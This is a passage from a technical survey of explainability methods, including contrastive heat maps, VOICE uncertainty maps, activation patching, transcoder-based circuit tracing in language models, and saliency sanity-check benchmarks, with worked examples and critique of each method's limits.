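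They also applied the method to a network that scores picture quality from 0 to 1. The network scored a compressed picture of a lighthouse at 0.58. The map for "Why 0.58, rather than 0.75?" marked distortion in the lighthouse, and the map for "rather than 1?" also marked the cliff and parts of the sky. These maps are less contrastive than they look, because the loss is the squared error (P − Q)², and its gradient is 2(P − Q) times the gradient of the score. For any one patch, changing Q can therefore change only the strength and sign of the map. The maps can still differ between patches because the network scores each patch separately.

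Contrast-CAM shows where the evidence lies but does not test whether changing it would produce Q. CEM and the method of Goyal and colleagues both keep making edits until the prediction changes. When AlRegib and Prabhushankar used Contrast-CAM to ask why a traffic sign forbidding a turn was not a stop sign, the map marked the sign's bottom left corner instead of the place where the letters would be. They suggest that the network had learned to detect a straight side there, since the stop sign was the only sign in the dataset with its shape. This is plausible, but testing it would require altering the corner and running the network again.

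### Counterfactual-CAM

Counterfactual-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues proposed in the Grad-CAM paper, reverses the sign of Grad-CAM's gradients. It is meant to answer "What if P were not in the picture?" and does not involve a class Q. For the picture of the dog and the cat, it marks the cat. Before ReLU, its map is the negative of Grad-CAM's, so it highlights cells that ReLU sets to zero in the Grad-CAM map. This is useful for seeing evidence against P. It does not show what the network would predict without the dog, because the dog is still in the picture.

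AlRegib and Prabhushankar also argue that Grad-CAM, Counterfactual-CAM and Contrast-CAM together give a "complete" explanation, and they support this with a seismic image in which the three maps cover everything. But Grad-CAM and Counterfactual-CAM together mark every cell whose value is not exactly zero, whatever the network has learned, so the coverage does not support the claim.

### VOICE: how much the contrastive maps differ

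In *VOICE*, Prabhushankar and AlRegib use contrastive maps to measure the uncertainty of a heat map:

1. Make a prediction P and an ordinary heat map for it.
2. Select every class with a probability above 0.00001.
3. Make a contrastive map for each of these classes.
4. Compute the variance of the maps at each pixel and rescale the result.

The result is a second heat map, the uncertainty map. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, Grad-CAM marked the dog's face, and the uncertainty map marked the areas above and below it, especially the snout. Prabhushankar and AlRegib suggest that the snout is marked as uncertain because other breeds have similar snouts.

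They base the method on a standard formula for variance,

V[y] = V[E(y | S)] + E[V(y | S)],

where y is the network's output and S is the picture masked with the heat map. They argue that masking tests address only the first term, and that the second comes from features the heat map left out. In the seventh lecture of their 2023 course, Prabhushankar and AlRegib call these features intractable, because there are too many combinations to try. They therefore consider only those that would change the prediction to another class.

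The formula corresponds only loosely to the method, because its second term concerns the variance of the network's output, while VOICE computes the variance of heat maps. In the formula for Contrast-CAM, the sum Σ_i p_i α_k^i is the same for every Q, so it doesn't affect the variance. If the program leaves out ReLU, the uncertainty map for Grad-CAM is therefore the variance of the ordinary Grad-CAM maps of the selected classes. Every selected class counts equally, whether its probability is 0.4 or 0.0001.

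### Testing VOICE on right and wrong predictions

Prabhushankar and AlRegib expected the heat map and the uncertainty map to overlap more when the network was wrong. The network would then be uncertain about the same regions it relied on. They measured the overlap by dividing the number of pixels above a threshold of 0.1 in both maps by the number above 0.1 in at least one.

The experiment used 500 ImageNet pictures, six networks and four explanation methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad. The table gives the average overlap for Grad-CAM.

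| Network | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.53 | 0.62 | 17% |
| SqueezeNet | 0.72 | 0.79 | 10% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 15% |
| VGG-16 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 33% |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 33% |
| Swin Transformer | 0.72 | 0.75 | 5% |

The overlap was higher for wrong predictions in 22 of the 24 combinations of network and method. A second measure, the mean of the uncertainty map divided by its standard deviation, was higher for wrong predictions in all 24, which means their uncertainty was spread more evenly over the picture.

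These averages do not establish how well the overlap identifies a single wrong prediction. No fixed cut-off would work for every network, since the average overlap for ResNet-18 when it is right (0.72) is well above that for VGG-16 when it is wrong (0.52). Users would also need to know whether the overlap predicts errors better than the network's own probability for P, which requires no extra computation.

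Both exceptions involve the Swin Transformer, the most accurate of the six networks and the only transformer. Its overlap was 14% lower for wrong predictions with Grad-CAM++ and 13% lower with Guided Backpropagation. For Grad-CAM++, the result depended on the threshold:

| Threshold | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.211 | 0.181 | −14% |
| 0.3 | 0.147 | 0.136 | −8% |
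| 0.4 | 0.099 | 0.103 | +4% |
| 0.5 | 0.059 | 0.074 | +25% |
| 0.7 | 0.021 | 0.036 | +73% |

Prabhushankar and AlRegib explain that the program enlarges a map of 7 by 7 cells to 224 by 224 pixels, which creates accidental overlap that a higher threshold removes. This may be part of the reason, but the final maps of ResNet-18 and DenseNet-169 are equally coarse, and both networks gave the expected result at a threshold of 0.1. The explanation also does not apply to Guided Backpropagation, which works at the level of pixels, and Prabhushankar and AlRegib did not report other thresholds for that method. The evidence for VOICE is therefore weaker for transformers than for convolutional networks.

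A large overlap does not always mean an error, either. VGG-16 correctly classified a picture from outside ImageNet, yet the overlap was larger than for an ordinary picture. VOICE may still help detect pictures altered to fool a network. When a small change to the photograph of the dog and cat made VGG-16 predict "boxer", Grad-CAM still marked the dog, but the uncertainty map moved to the cat's face. This is only one picture, and Prabhushankar and AlRegib say detecting such cases will need new measures.

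VOICE works only with gradient-based methods. It inherits the category of the method it is applied to, so it is non-interventionist with Grad-CAM and interventionist with SmoothGrad.

### Using contrastive gradients to improve predictions

The gains from Contrastive Reasoning are evidence against the 2023 lecture's claim that implicit methods are only post hoc. AlRegib and Prabhushankar themselves write in their 2022 article that contrastive and counterfactual explanations can contribute actively to training and prediction.

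In the experiments behind these gains, the original network first makes a prediction. The program then computes contrastive gradients and passes them to a small second network, which makes the final prediction. The gradients are post hoc relative to the first prediction but come before the final one. They improve the system's answers without changing the original network.

This does not make Contrast-CAM's heat maps more faithful. The maps explain the first network's prediction, and the second network may make a different prediction, which would need its own explanation. The gains show that the gradients contain useful information, but a heat map displays only a small part of it.

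AlRegib and Prabhushankar also say that CEM's pertinent negatives play a role in training networks, but Dhurandhar and colleagues mention improving a model only as a possible future use.

### Text, speech and generated pictures

Contrastive explanations also work for text. Jacovi and colleagues use the last layer of a text classifier, which computes the logit of class i as w_i · h, where h is the list of activations that reaches the layer. The logit of P minus the logit of Q is u · h, where u = w_P − w_Q. They project h onto u, which removes everything in h that does not affect this difference.

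For example, let h = (2, 5), w_P = (3, 1) and w_Q = (1, 1). The logits are 11 and 7, and u = (2, 0). The projection of h onto u is also (2, 0). It keeps P's lead of 4 and removes the second activation, which adds 5 to both logits. Contrast-CAM does something similar when the network is almost certain of P, because it also weights features by the difference between the two classes.

Jacovi and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a language model, on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Models that do this often rely on whether the sentences share words. The researchers removed the information about shared words from h and measured how much the probability of "follows" fell relative to the foil. It fell by 0.433 when the foil was "neutral" but by only 0.006 when the foil was "contradicts". An explanation without a foil would not have shown that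 shared words were a reason to predict "follows" rather than "neutral", but hardly a reason to predict it rather than "contradicts".

The small value needs some caution because the procedure removes only information that a linear classifier can detect, and Jacovi and colleagues note that earlier layers may have used the shared words in other ways. This version of their method is explicit because it needs examples labelled for the concept, and non-interventionist because it changes h instead of the text. They test individual words by replacing them with a mask, which is interventionist. The models they use were trained on text containing masks, so the altered text should be less off-distribution than a photograph with a grey patch.

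In *The Unheard Alternative*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) extended contrastive explanations to speech-to-text models. Their method estimates how each region of the spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time, affects the choice between two outputs. They applied it to translation into languages that require a choice of grammatical gender, and report that it accurately identified the parts of the sound that influenced the choice of gender.

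For images, newer methods use generative models to produce a realistic version of the image that the classifier assigns to another class. In *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej (2024) point out that earlier methods change many parts of an image at once, which makes it hard to tell which change mattered. Their method changes only one region, which the user can draw by hand. A generative model fills in the region, guided by the classifier.

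If the prediction changes, the reason must lie in that region, because the rest of the picture is unchanged. This answers "Why P, rather than Q?" more precisely than a picture with changes throughout. Like RISE with infilling, the method is interventionist and explicit, and its explanations depend partly on the generative model. Two generators could fill the same region differently and so lead to different explanations of the same prediction.

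## Activation patching and circuit tracing in language models

AlRegib and Prabhushankar wrote their definitions with image classifiers in mind and did not classify activation patching or circuit tracing, which study the inside of language models. Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of a model into another. Circuit tracing builds a more readable stand-in for part of the model. Placing both methods sensibly in the four categories requires a wider definition of "interventionist".

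A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. Most language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a head's attention pattern determines how much it copies from each earlier token. Feed-forward layers, also called MLPs, then process each token's numbers separately.

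### How activation patching works

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the method as three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation, such as the output of one attention head, with the stored value from the clean run.

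If the model answers "Paris" in the third run but not in the second, the copied activation matters for the answer. The effect of a single activation is usually smaller than that, so researchers measure the change in the logit difference, LD, which here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome":

patching effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted).

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −2 in the patched run, the effect is 2/8 = 0.25. Repeating the patched run for each head gives a map of which heads matter, whereas a heat map marks parts of the input.

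### The indirect object in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small predicts the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

Across 100,000 such sentences, the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy of 79.7% for the same model and task, probably because it counts an answer as right only if the name is more probable than every other token.

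Wang and colleagues used a variant called path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence and inserted activations from a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along chosen paths. The first paths they tested led from each head to the logits without passing through another head. Patching three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer number, then head number), caused a large drop in the logit difference.

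These heads attended mainly to "Mary". To test whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues simulated what each head would output if it attended to a single name. The name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They therefore call these heads name movers.

They then looked for heads that influence where the name movers attend. Four heads, which they call S-inhibition heads, steer the name movers away from "John", and others detect that "John" has appeared twice. The full circuit has 26 heads, which together find the names, discard the repeated one and output the one that remains.

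The circuit also shows why removing a part can be misleading. When the researchers removed the name movers, other heads that normally do little took over the copying, so the change in output alone would underestimate the name movers' role. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, make the model less likely to choose the right name. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being overconfident. The circuit failed the most demanding of their tests, so it is not a complete account of how the model does the task.

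Simple activation patching finds less of this circuit. Zhang and Nanda patched one head at a time and counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average effect. Using logit difference as the metric, they found one of the three name movers and three of the four S-inhibition heads. Every head they found was in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

### Does patching alter the input?

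Activation patching is non-explicit because it uses the trained model as it is, without fitting an approximation to it. Some versions need more than the model. For example, Wang and colleagues tested their circuit by replacing the output of each head outside it with that head's average output over a set of reference sentences. Those sentences serve a similar purpose to the example pictures in TCAV, so this version could count as explicit.

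The distinction between interventionist and non-interventionist methods is harder to apply. The 2022 definition refers to "changes in data", and Prabhushankar and AlRegib kept almost the same wording in 2024. Standard activation patching counts as interventionist under this wording, since the corrupted prompt is an edited copy of the clean one. But the second and third runs use the same prompt, and the change being tested is inside the network. A researcher can also set an attention head's output to zero, which requires only the original prompt. Read literally, both definitions make that method non-interventionist, even though it intervenes inside the network.

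It would be more useful to call a method interventionist if it has to alter either the input or the values the network computes from it. This would cover all forms of activation patching, as well as the method of Goyal and colleagues, which swaps activations between two pictures and which the 2022 table already lists as interventionist.

Patching is also closer to an intervention in Pearl's sense than covering part of a picture is. It sets one variable in the computation and recomputes everything downstream. The researcher knows exactly which numbers changed, but not necessarily what they represent.

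### States the model would never reach

A patched run mixes activations from two prompts, so it may put the model in a state that no real prompt would produce. This risk depends partly on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. One common method adds random noise to the embeddings of the key words, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's word embeddings. Another replaces the key words with similar ones, as in the Colosseum example.

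Zhang and Nanda found that adding noise and replacing words can give different results. When they looked for the layers where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak with replaced words, which hardly stood out. In GPT-2 small, head 0.10 normally helps detect the repeated name, but with noise it seemed to harm performance. Its usual attention to the first mention of the name had largely disappeared, which suggests that the noise had disrupted the mechanism under study.

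They recommend replacing words, because both prompts are then ordinary sentences. This removes the most obvious source of off-distribution inputs, but placing the output of one head from the Eiffel Tower prompt among activations from the Colosseum prompt may still create an unusual combination.

### Attribution patching

Patching every head of GPT-2 small takes 144 extra runs for each pair of prompts, and larger models have far more components. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass:

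change in LD ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂LD/∂a,

where a is the activation of interest and the gradient comes from the corrupted run. The formula resembles TCAV's derivative, with the difference between two runs in place of a concept direction.

The gradient is accurate only for small changes, and the difference between the two runs may be large. Suppose the logit difference depends on one activation as 4a − a². The gradient is then 4 − 2a, and the estimate can go wrong in two ways:

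| Corrupted a | Clean a | True change | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | −4 | 0 |

The first estimate is four times too large. The second is worse for a researcher who uses attribution patching to choose which components to examine, because it can lead them to skip one that matters.

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two kinds of failure that cause many such false negatives. Attention is one likely source, because attention weights level off near 0 and 1, where the gradient is close to zero even if a large change would matter. Kramár and colleagues modified the method to address both kinds of failure and showed how to bound the probability of remaining false negatives. Even the unmodified method did better than the other fast approximations they tested.

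*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes estimating the effect of every head, using a reliability score to flag suspect estimates, and correcting only those with a second-order term, which accounts for curvature. In the example above, this term is minus the square of the difference in *a*. Its values are −9 and −4, which correct both estimates exactly. A real network is not a quadratic function, so some error would normally remain.

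Attribution patching never puts the model into a mixed state. Only the edited prompt makes it interventionist.

### Transcoders and replacement models

Knowing that a head or a neuron matters does not tell a researcher what it represents, and many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Gao and colleagues dealt with this by training new models with very few connections. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, kept the original model and trained a second network, a transcoder, to imitate the original's feed-forward layers. Only a small share of the transcoder's units, called features, are active at any one token, and many features correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or words that begin with D.

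Their version is a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ),

where E_ℓ is a matrix of learned weights and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The imitation of the feed-forward output at layer ℓ is

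ŷ_ℓ = Σ_(k≤ℓ) D_(k→ℓ) a_k,

where D_(k→ℓ) holds the learned weights from features at layer k to the output at layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ_ℓ and the true output y_ℓ, summed over the layers, plus a penalty for active features. Nobody tells the transcoder which concepts to represent. Researchers label features afterwards, mainly by reading texts that activate them.

Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, trained transcoders on two models:

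| Model | Features in the largest transcoder | Active features per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

Training a transcoder for an open model with 9 billion parameters takes an estimated 3,800 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI. This training is needed only once per model, and researchers can then use the transcoder for any number of prompts.

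Replacing all the feed-forward layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model. The replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with high confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher, but the gap is still large. Errors can accumulate because each layer of the replacement model works on the imperfect output of the layers before it.

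To explain a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They fix the attention patterns and the scaling factors that normalise the residual stream at their values from the original run. At each layer and token, they add an error term, y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ, to correct for the difference between the original and the imitation.

The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the transcoder is good. A transcoder that always output zero would also match, because the error terms would supply the entire output of the feed-forward layers. The useful measure is how much of the computation passes through features instead of error terms.

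### From features to an attribution graph

With attention fixed, earlier features affect later ones in a simple way. If feature s has activation a_s and the weight from s to feature t is w_(s→t), the influence of s on t is

A_(s→t) = a_s w_(s→t).

The total input to t, before the threshold, is the sum of these influences. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 2 × 1.5 = 3 from a "Texas" feature, 1 × 1 = 1 from a "capital" feature and 1 from an error term. The total is 5, and the fifth of it that comes from the error term is unexplained.

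An attribution graph has a node for each active feature, each token of the prompt, each error term and each likely output. Its edges represent the influences between these nodes. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program scores each node by its influence on the output along all paths and removes the least influential ones. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten, and the remaining nodes explain about 20% less of the behaviour. Researchers then manually group features with similar roles.

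Circuit tracing is explicit under both definitions because a transcoder is a separate network and approximates part of the original. The transcoder is a surrogate, like LIME's linear model, but it approximates internal activations over a large collection of texts rather than outputs near one input.

The graph itself is non-interventionist, because a program computes it by backpropagation from the original, unaltered prompt. Researchers then test the graph by intervening on features in the original model. The graph can be computed without these tests, but Ameisen and colleagues treat an untested graph only as a hypothesis about the original model.

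### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the state's capital, or it might have learned to associate Dallas with Austin directly.

The attribution graph contained evidence of two paths from "Dallas" to "Austin". In one, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". The other path was more direct.

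To test the longer path, the researchers suppressed groups of features in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but left the features for naming a capital almost unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they instead suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the state was an intermediate step, because a direct association between Dallas and Austin would not produce the capital of California.

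The results of a test on arithmetic matched the graph less closely: it identified the right path but did not predict exactly what would happen when part of that path was suppressed. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for the 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as though it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91.

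These are examples where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so a user who needs an explanation of one particular output will probably not get a satisfying one.

### How demanding the tests are

Some of the agreement between graphs and tests is guaranteed. When researchers change a feature, they hold the feed-forward outputs at calculated values up to a chosen layer. Up to that layer, the direct effects on other features must match the graph, because both follow from the same fixed weights. Only effects in later layers can contradict the graph. Lindsey and colleagues consider the effect on the model's answer the most important evidence, because its agreement with the graph is not guaranteed.

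Other choices in the tests also favour the graph. The researchers keep attention patterns fixed, and they usually report the range of layers where the change has the most effect. Setting a feature to zero often changes the answer too little, so they set it to a negative multiple of its original value. A feature's activation is never negative in normal use, so this puts the model in an artificial state. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they need such strong changes because their features capture only part of each mechanism. This may be right, but a strong enough change could also alter the answer by disrupting the model.

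They also tested the graphs more systematically, removing each feature in turn across 20 prompts and measuring the effect on later features in the original model. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. In another test, they made the same changes in the original model and in the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for a long chain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the 18-layer model used in this work is relatively small.

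### What an attribution graph leaves out

Error terms can hide the part of the computation that matters most. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malicious software in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitalization. The model refused, but the researchers could not trace what triggered the refusal because almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms. They say that interesting mechanisms are often visible despite the errors and that better transcoders should reduce the errors. The error terms at least show the user where the explanation is incomplete. But transcoders are likely to do worst on unusual prompts, which are often the ones a tester most wants to understand.

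The fixed attention patterns are a more basic limitation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally" but not why the model attended to it. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the label "(B)" but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

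The same limitation would probably apply to the sentence about Mary and John. In the crucial step of that circuit, some heads steer the attention of others away from "John". Path patching revealed this step, but a graph with fixed attention would take its result as given. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose cases where attention is not central to the computation. They propose to explain attention by pairs of features, one at the attending token and one at the token it attends to, although the number of pairs would be very large.

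Graphs also omit inactive features by default. Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know that the "can't answer" features would have been active without this suppression. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This comparison supplies the missing information by changing the input, so the extended method is interventionist.

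Finally, a replacement model may reach the same result as the original model by different steps. Cross-layer features can skip layers, which makes graphs shorter. For one question about capitals, the average path had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had a separate transcoder. In another case, the separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly strengthening one another, while the cross-layer transcoder reduced this to features in the first layer. If the original model really uses the repeated exchange, the simpler graph shows the wrong mechanism. Training the replacement model on varied text, and to imitate every layer instead of just the final output, should limit such differences, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure can rule them out.

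### Newer replacement models

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for models whose weights are public. Neuronpedia, which hosts the interactive graphs, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations.

Some later replacement models have done better on the standard measures. One of these, the replacement score, is the share of influence on the output that runs from the prompt through features instead of error terms. Ameisen and colleagues report 0.61 for one example graph, and 0.37 when each layer has its own transcoder. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library, reports about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The models and prompts differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

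*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that the replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time. This is far above the 50% for the 18-layer model, but the prompts came from the paper's own tasks, not from a set chosen to exclude easy tokens. The paper did not find a certain kind of circuit in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, and it takes the high agreement as proof that a poor replacement was not the reason. The agreement doesn't prove this, because a replacement can choose the same tokens as the original without using the same circuit.

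Errors also accumulate across layers in image models. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), replacing the late feed-forward layers of an image model barely affected its performance, but performance fell when the replacement covered every layer and every image patch.

### Sparse features against ordinary neurons

Transcoders are worth training only if they do better than the model's own neurons. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did better on every measure they used. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested a stronger version of the neuron approach, which keeps only the most active neurons in each layer, about 50 per token, and trains a linear map to correct the combined output.

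With this correction, the neurons reproduced the original model's predicted probabilities more closely than transcoders did across several models, although the transcoders reproduced the activations more accurately. Some of what transcoders learn therefore helps them reproduce the activations without making their predictions more faithful.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features nearly copy single neurons. In 13 public transcoders, these near copies accounted for a large share of the feature activity in late layers, often around half. The remaining features varied more between training runs and did not match how the original layer responds to small changes. An attribution graph may therefore depend partly on which transcoder the researcher happened to train. LIME has a similar instability, but checking for it in transcoders takes much more computation because it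 requires training another one.

Transcoders kept an advantage for very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The best-matching transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best-matching neuron almost never was. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their highest activations, but harder at lower activations, where the neurons mixed several concepts. Some transcoders also had higher replacement scores than the neurons.

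Whether a graph is built from features or neurons also affects its category. A graph built from all of a model's neurons needs no transcoder, so it would be non-explicit, though much harder to read. Dropping the weaker neurons simplifies the graph but makes it an approximation again, especially if a trained correction is added. Shabalin and Piotrowski built graphs from neurons for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and found neurons linked to apology and distress when the model was in a state resembling distress. They used another language model, Claude Haiku, to pick out the relevant neurons from the candidates, so even this simpler approach needed outside help to make the graph readable.

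## Do the categories predict how well a method works?

The two distinctions don't reliably predict how well a method works, since methods in the same category often perform differently on the same test. The largest differences in the tests below are between methods that share a category, and methods from different categories sometimes fail in the same way.

Few tests compare several methods on equal terms, because researchers usually evaluate a new method in their own way. AlRegib and Prabhushankar counted ten methods that relied on people's direct judgements of the explanations, and found that only three of these evaluations used random trials. In the others, researchers may have chosen pictures that suited their method. (The three do not include LIME, although Ribeiro and colleagues also ran experiments with people.)

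### Scrambling the network's weights

A heat map that explains what a network has learned should change if the network loses what it learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a network's weights with random ones. They started at the output layer and worked back toward the input, making a new heat map after each step. In another version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the rest alone.

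Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation gave opposite results, although both are non-explicit and non-interventionist. Both are also white-box and gradient-based, so they match on the other two design choices in the 2022 article. Grad-CAM's maps changed when the weights were randomized, but Guided Backpropagation's maps stayed almost the same even when no learned weights were left. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a fixed filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network.

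Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the two maps, also failed the test. This weakens the evidence from the human studies in the Grad-CAM paper, which tested Guided Grad-CAM. Workers may have responded partly to clean outlines that had little to do with what the network had learned.

The contrast between Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation depends somewhat on the similarity measure. On structural similarity, a common measure, Grad-CAM's maps for a scrambled Inception network stayed about as close to the originals as Guided Backpropagation's did. This may be because Grad-CAM's maps are coarse and smooth, so any two of them look fairly alike.

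Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new pictures, so their heat maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the label.

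Integrated Gradients had mixed results in both tests, and so did gradient times input, even though only Integrated Gradients alters the input. The signs of the values changed, but the maps still showed the outline of the object. A small example shows why. Suppose a linear network receives four pixels, two of them black:

| Pixel value | Learned weight | Value × learned weight | Random weight | Value × random weight |
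|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | −2 | −10 |
| 3 | −2 | −6 | 1 | 3 |

Both maps mark the same two pixels, because a black pixel gets a score of zero whatever its weight. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the same values as gradient times input in this example.

Guided Backpropagation, a non-explicit method, also shares its weakness with DeconvNet, an explicit one. Adebayo and colleagues cite work by Nie and colleagues, who found that both methods seem to partly reconstruct the input picture, whatever the network has learned.

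A method's result can also depend on the test pictures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both marked the relevant object, and their maps looked different for a random network, so both passed. In a photograph of a single object, a faithful map and an edge detector may mark mostly the same pixels, which makes the original test harder to interpret.

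### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to avoid the problem of off-distribution masked pictures with a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain):

1. Make a heat map for every picture in the training and test sets.
2. Replace a fixed share of the pixels in each picture with the average colour, starting with those the heat map ranks highest.
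3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures and measure its accuracy on the altered test set.

If the heat maps ranked the pixels well, the new network should do badly, because the useful information has gone.

A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ImageNet pictures correctly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such pictures reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the pictures' unfamiliar look rather than from missing information.

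They also checked the test on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They deliberately used the worst possible ranking, which removed the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy fell only after 75% of the features were gone, which correctly showed that the ranking was bad.

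The table shows results for Food 101, a set of food photographs on which the network was 84.54% accurate before any pixels were removed. A good ranking should give low accuracy after removal. The last column comes from the reverse test, which keeps only the highest-ranked pixels, so accuracy there should be high. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each gradient before averaging over the noisy copies, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients instead of the average.

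| Ranking | Alters the input? | Accuracy with top 90% removed | Accuracy with only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 68.37 | 68.13 |
| Edge detector | – | 69.58 | 69.08 |
| Guided Backpropagation | No | 75.69 | 77.31 |
| Gradient | No | 78.36 | 78.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | 80.87 | 82.35 |
| SmoothGrad | Yes | 83.14 | 83.30 |
| VarGrad | Yes | 15.69 | 74.24 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | Yes | 8.34 | 73.05 |

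SmoothGrad did worst in the removal test and SmoothGrad-Squared did best, although both run the network on the same kind of noisy copies and compute the same gradients. The only difference is that SmoothGrad averages the gradients, while SmoothGrad-Squared squares them before averaging. If one pixel's gradient is +3 on one noisy copy and −3 on another, and a second pixel's gradient is +1 on both, SmoothGrad scores the pixels 0 and 1, but SmoothGrad-Squared scores them 9 and 1, which reverses their order. No distinction based on what a method needs or what it does to the input could separate these two methods.

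Hooker and colleagues write that gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal. In their own figures, however, Guided Backpropagation did slightly better than the random ranking on Food 101 with 10% of the pixels removed. Accuracy was 80.06% for Guided Backpropagation and 80.66% for the random ranking, and lower accuracy is better here.

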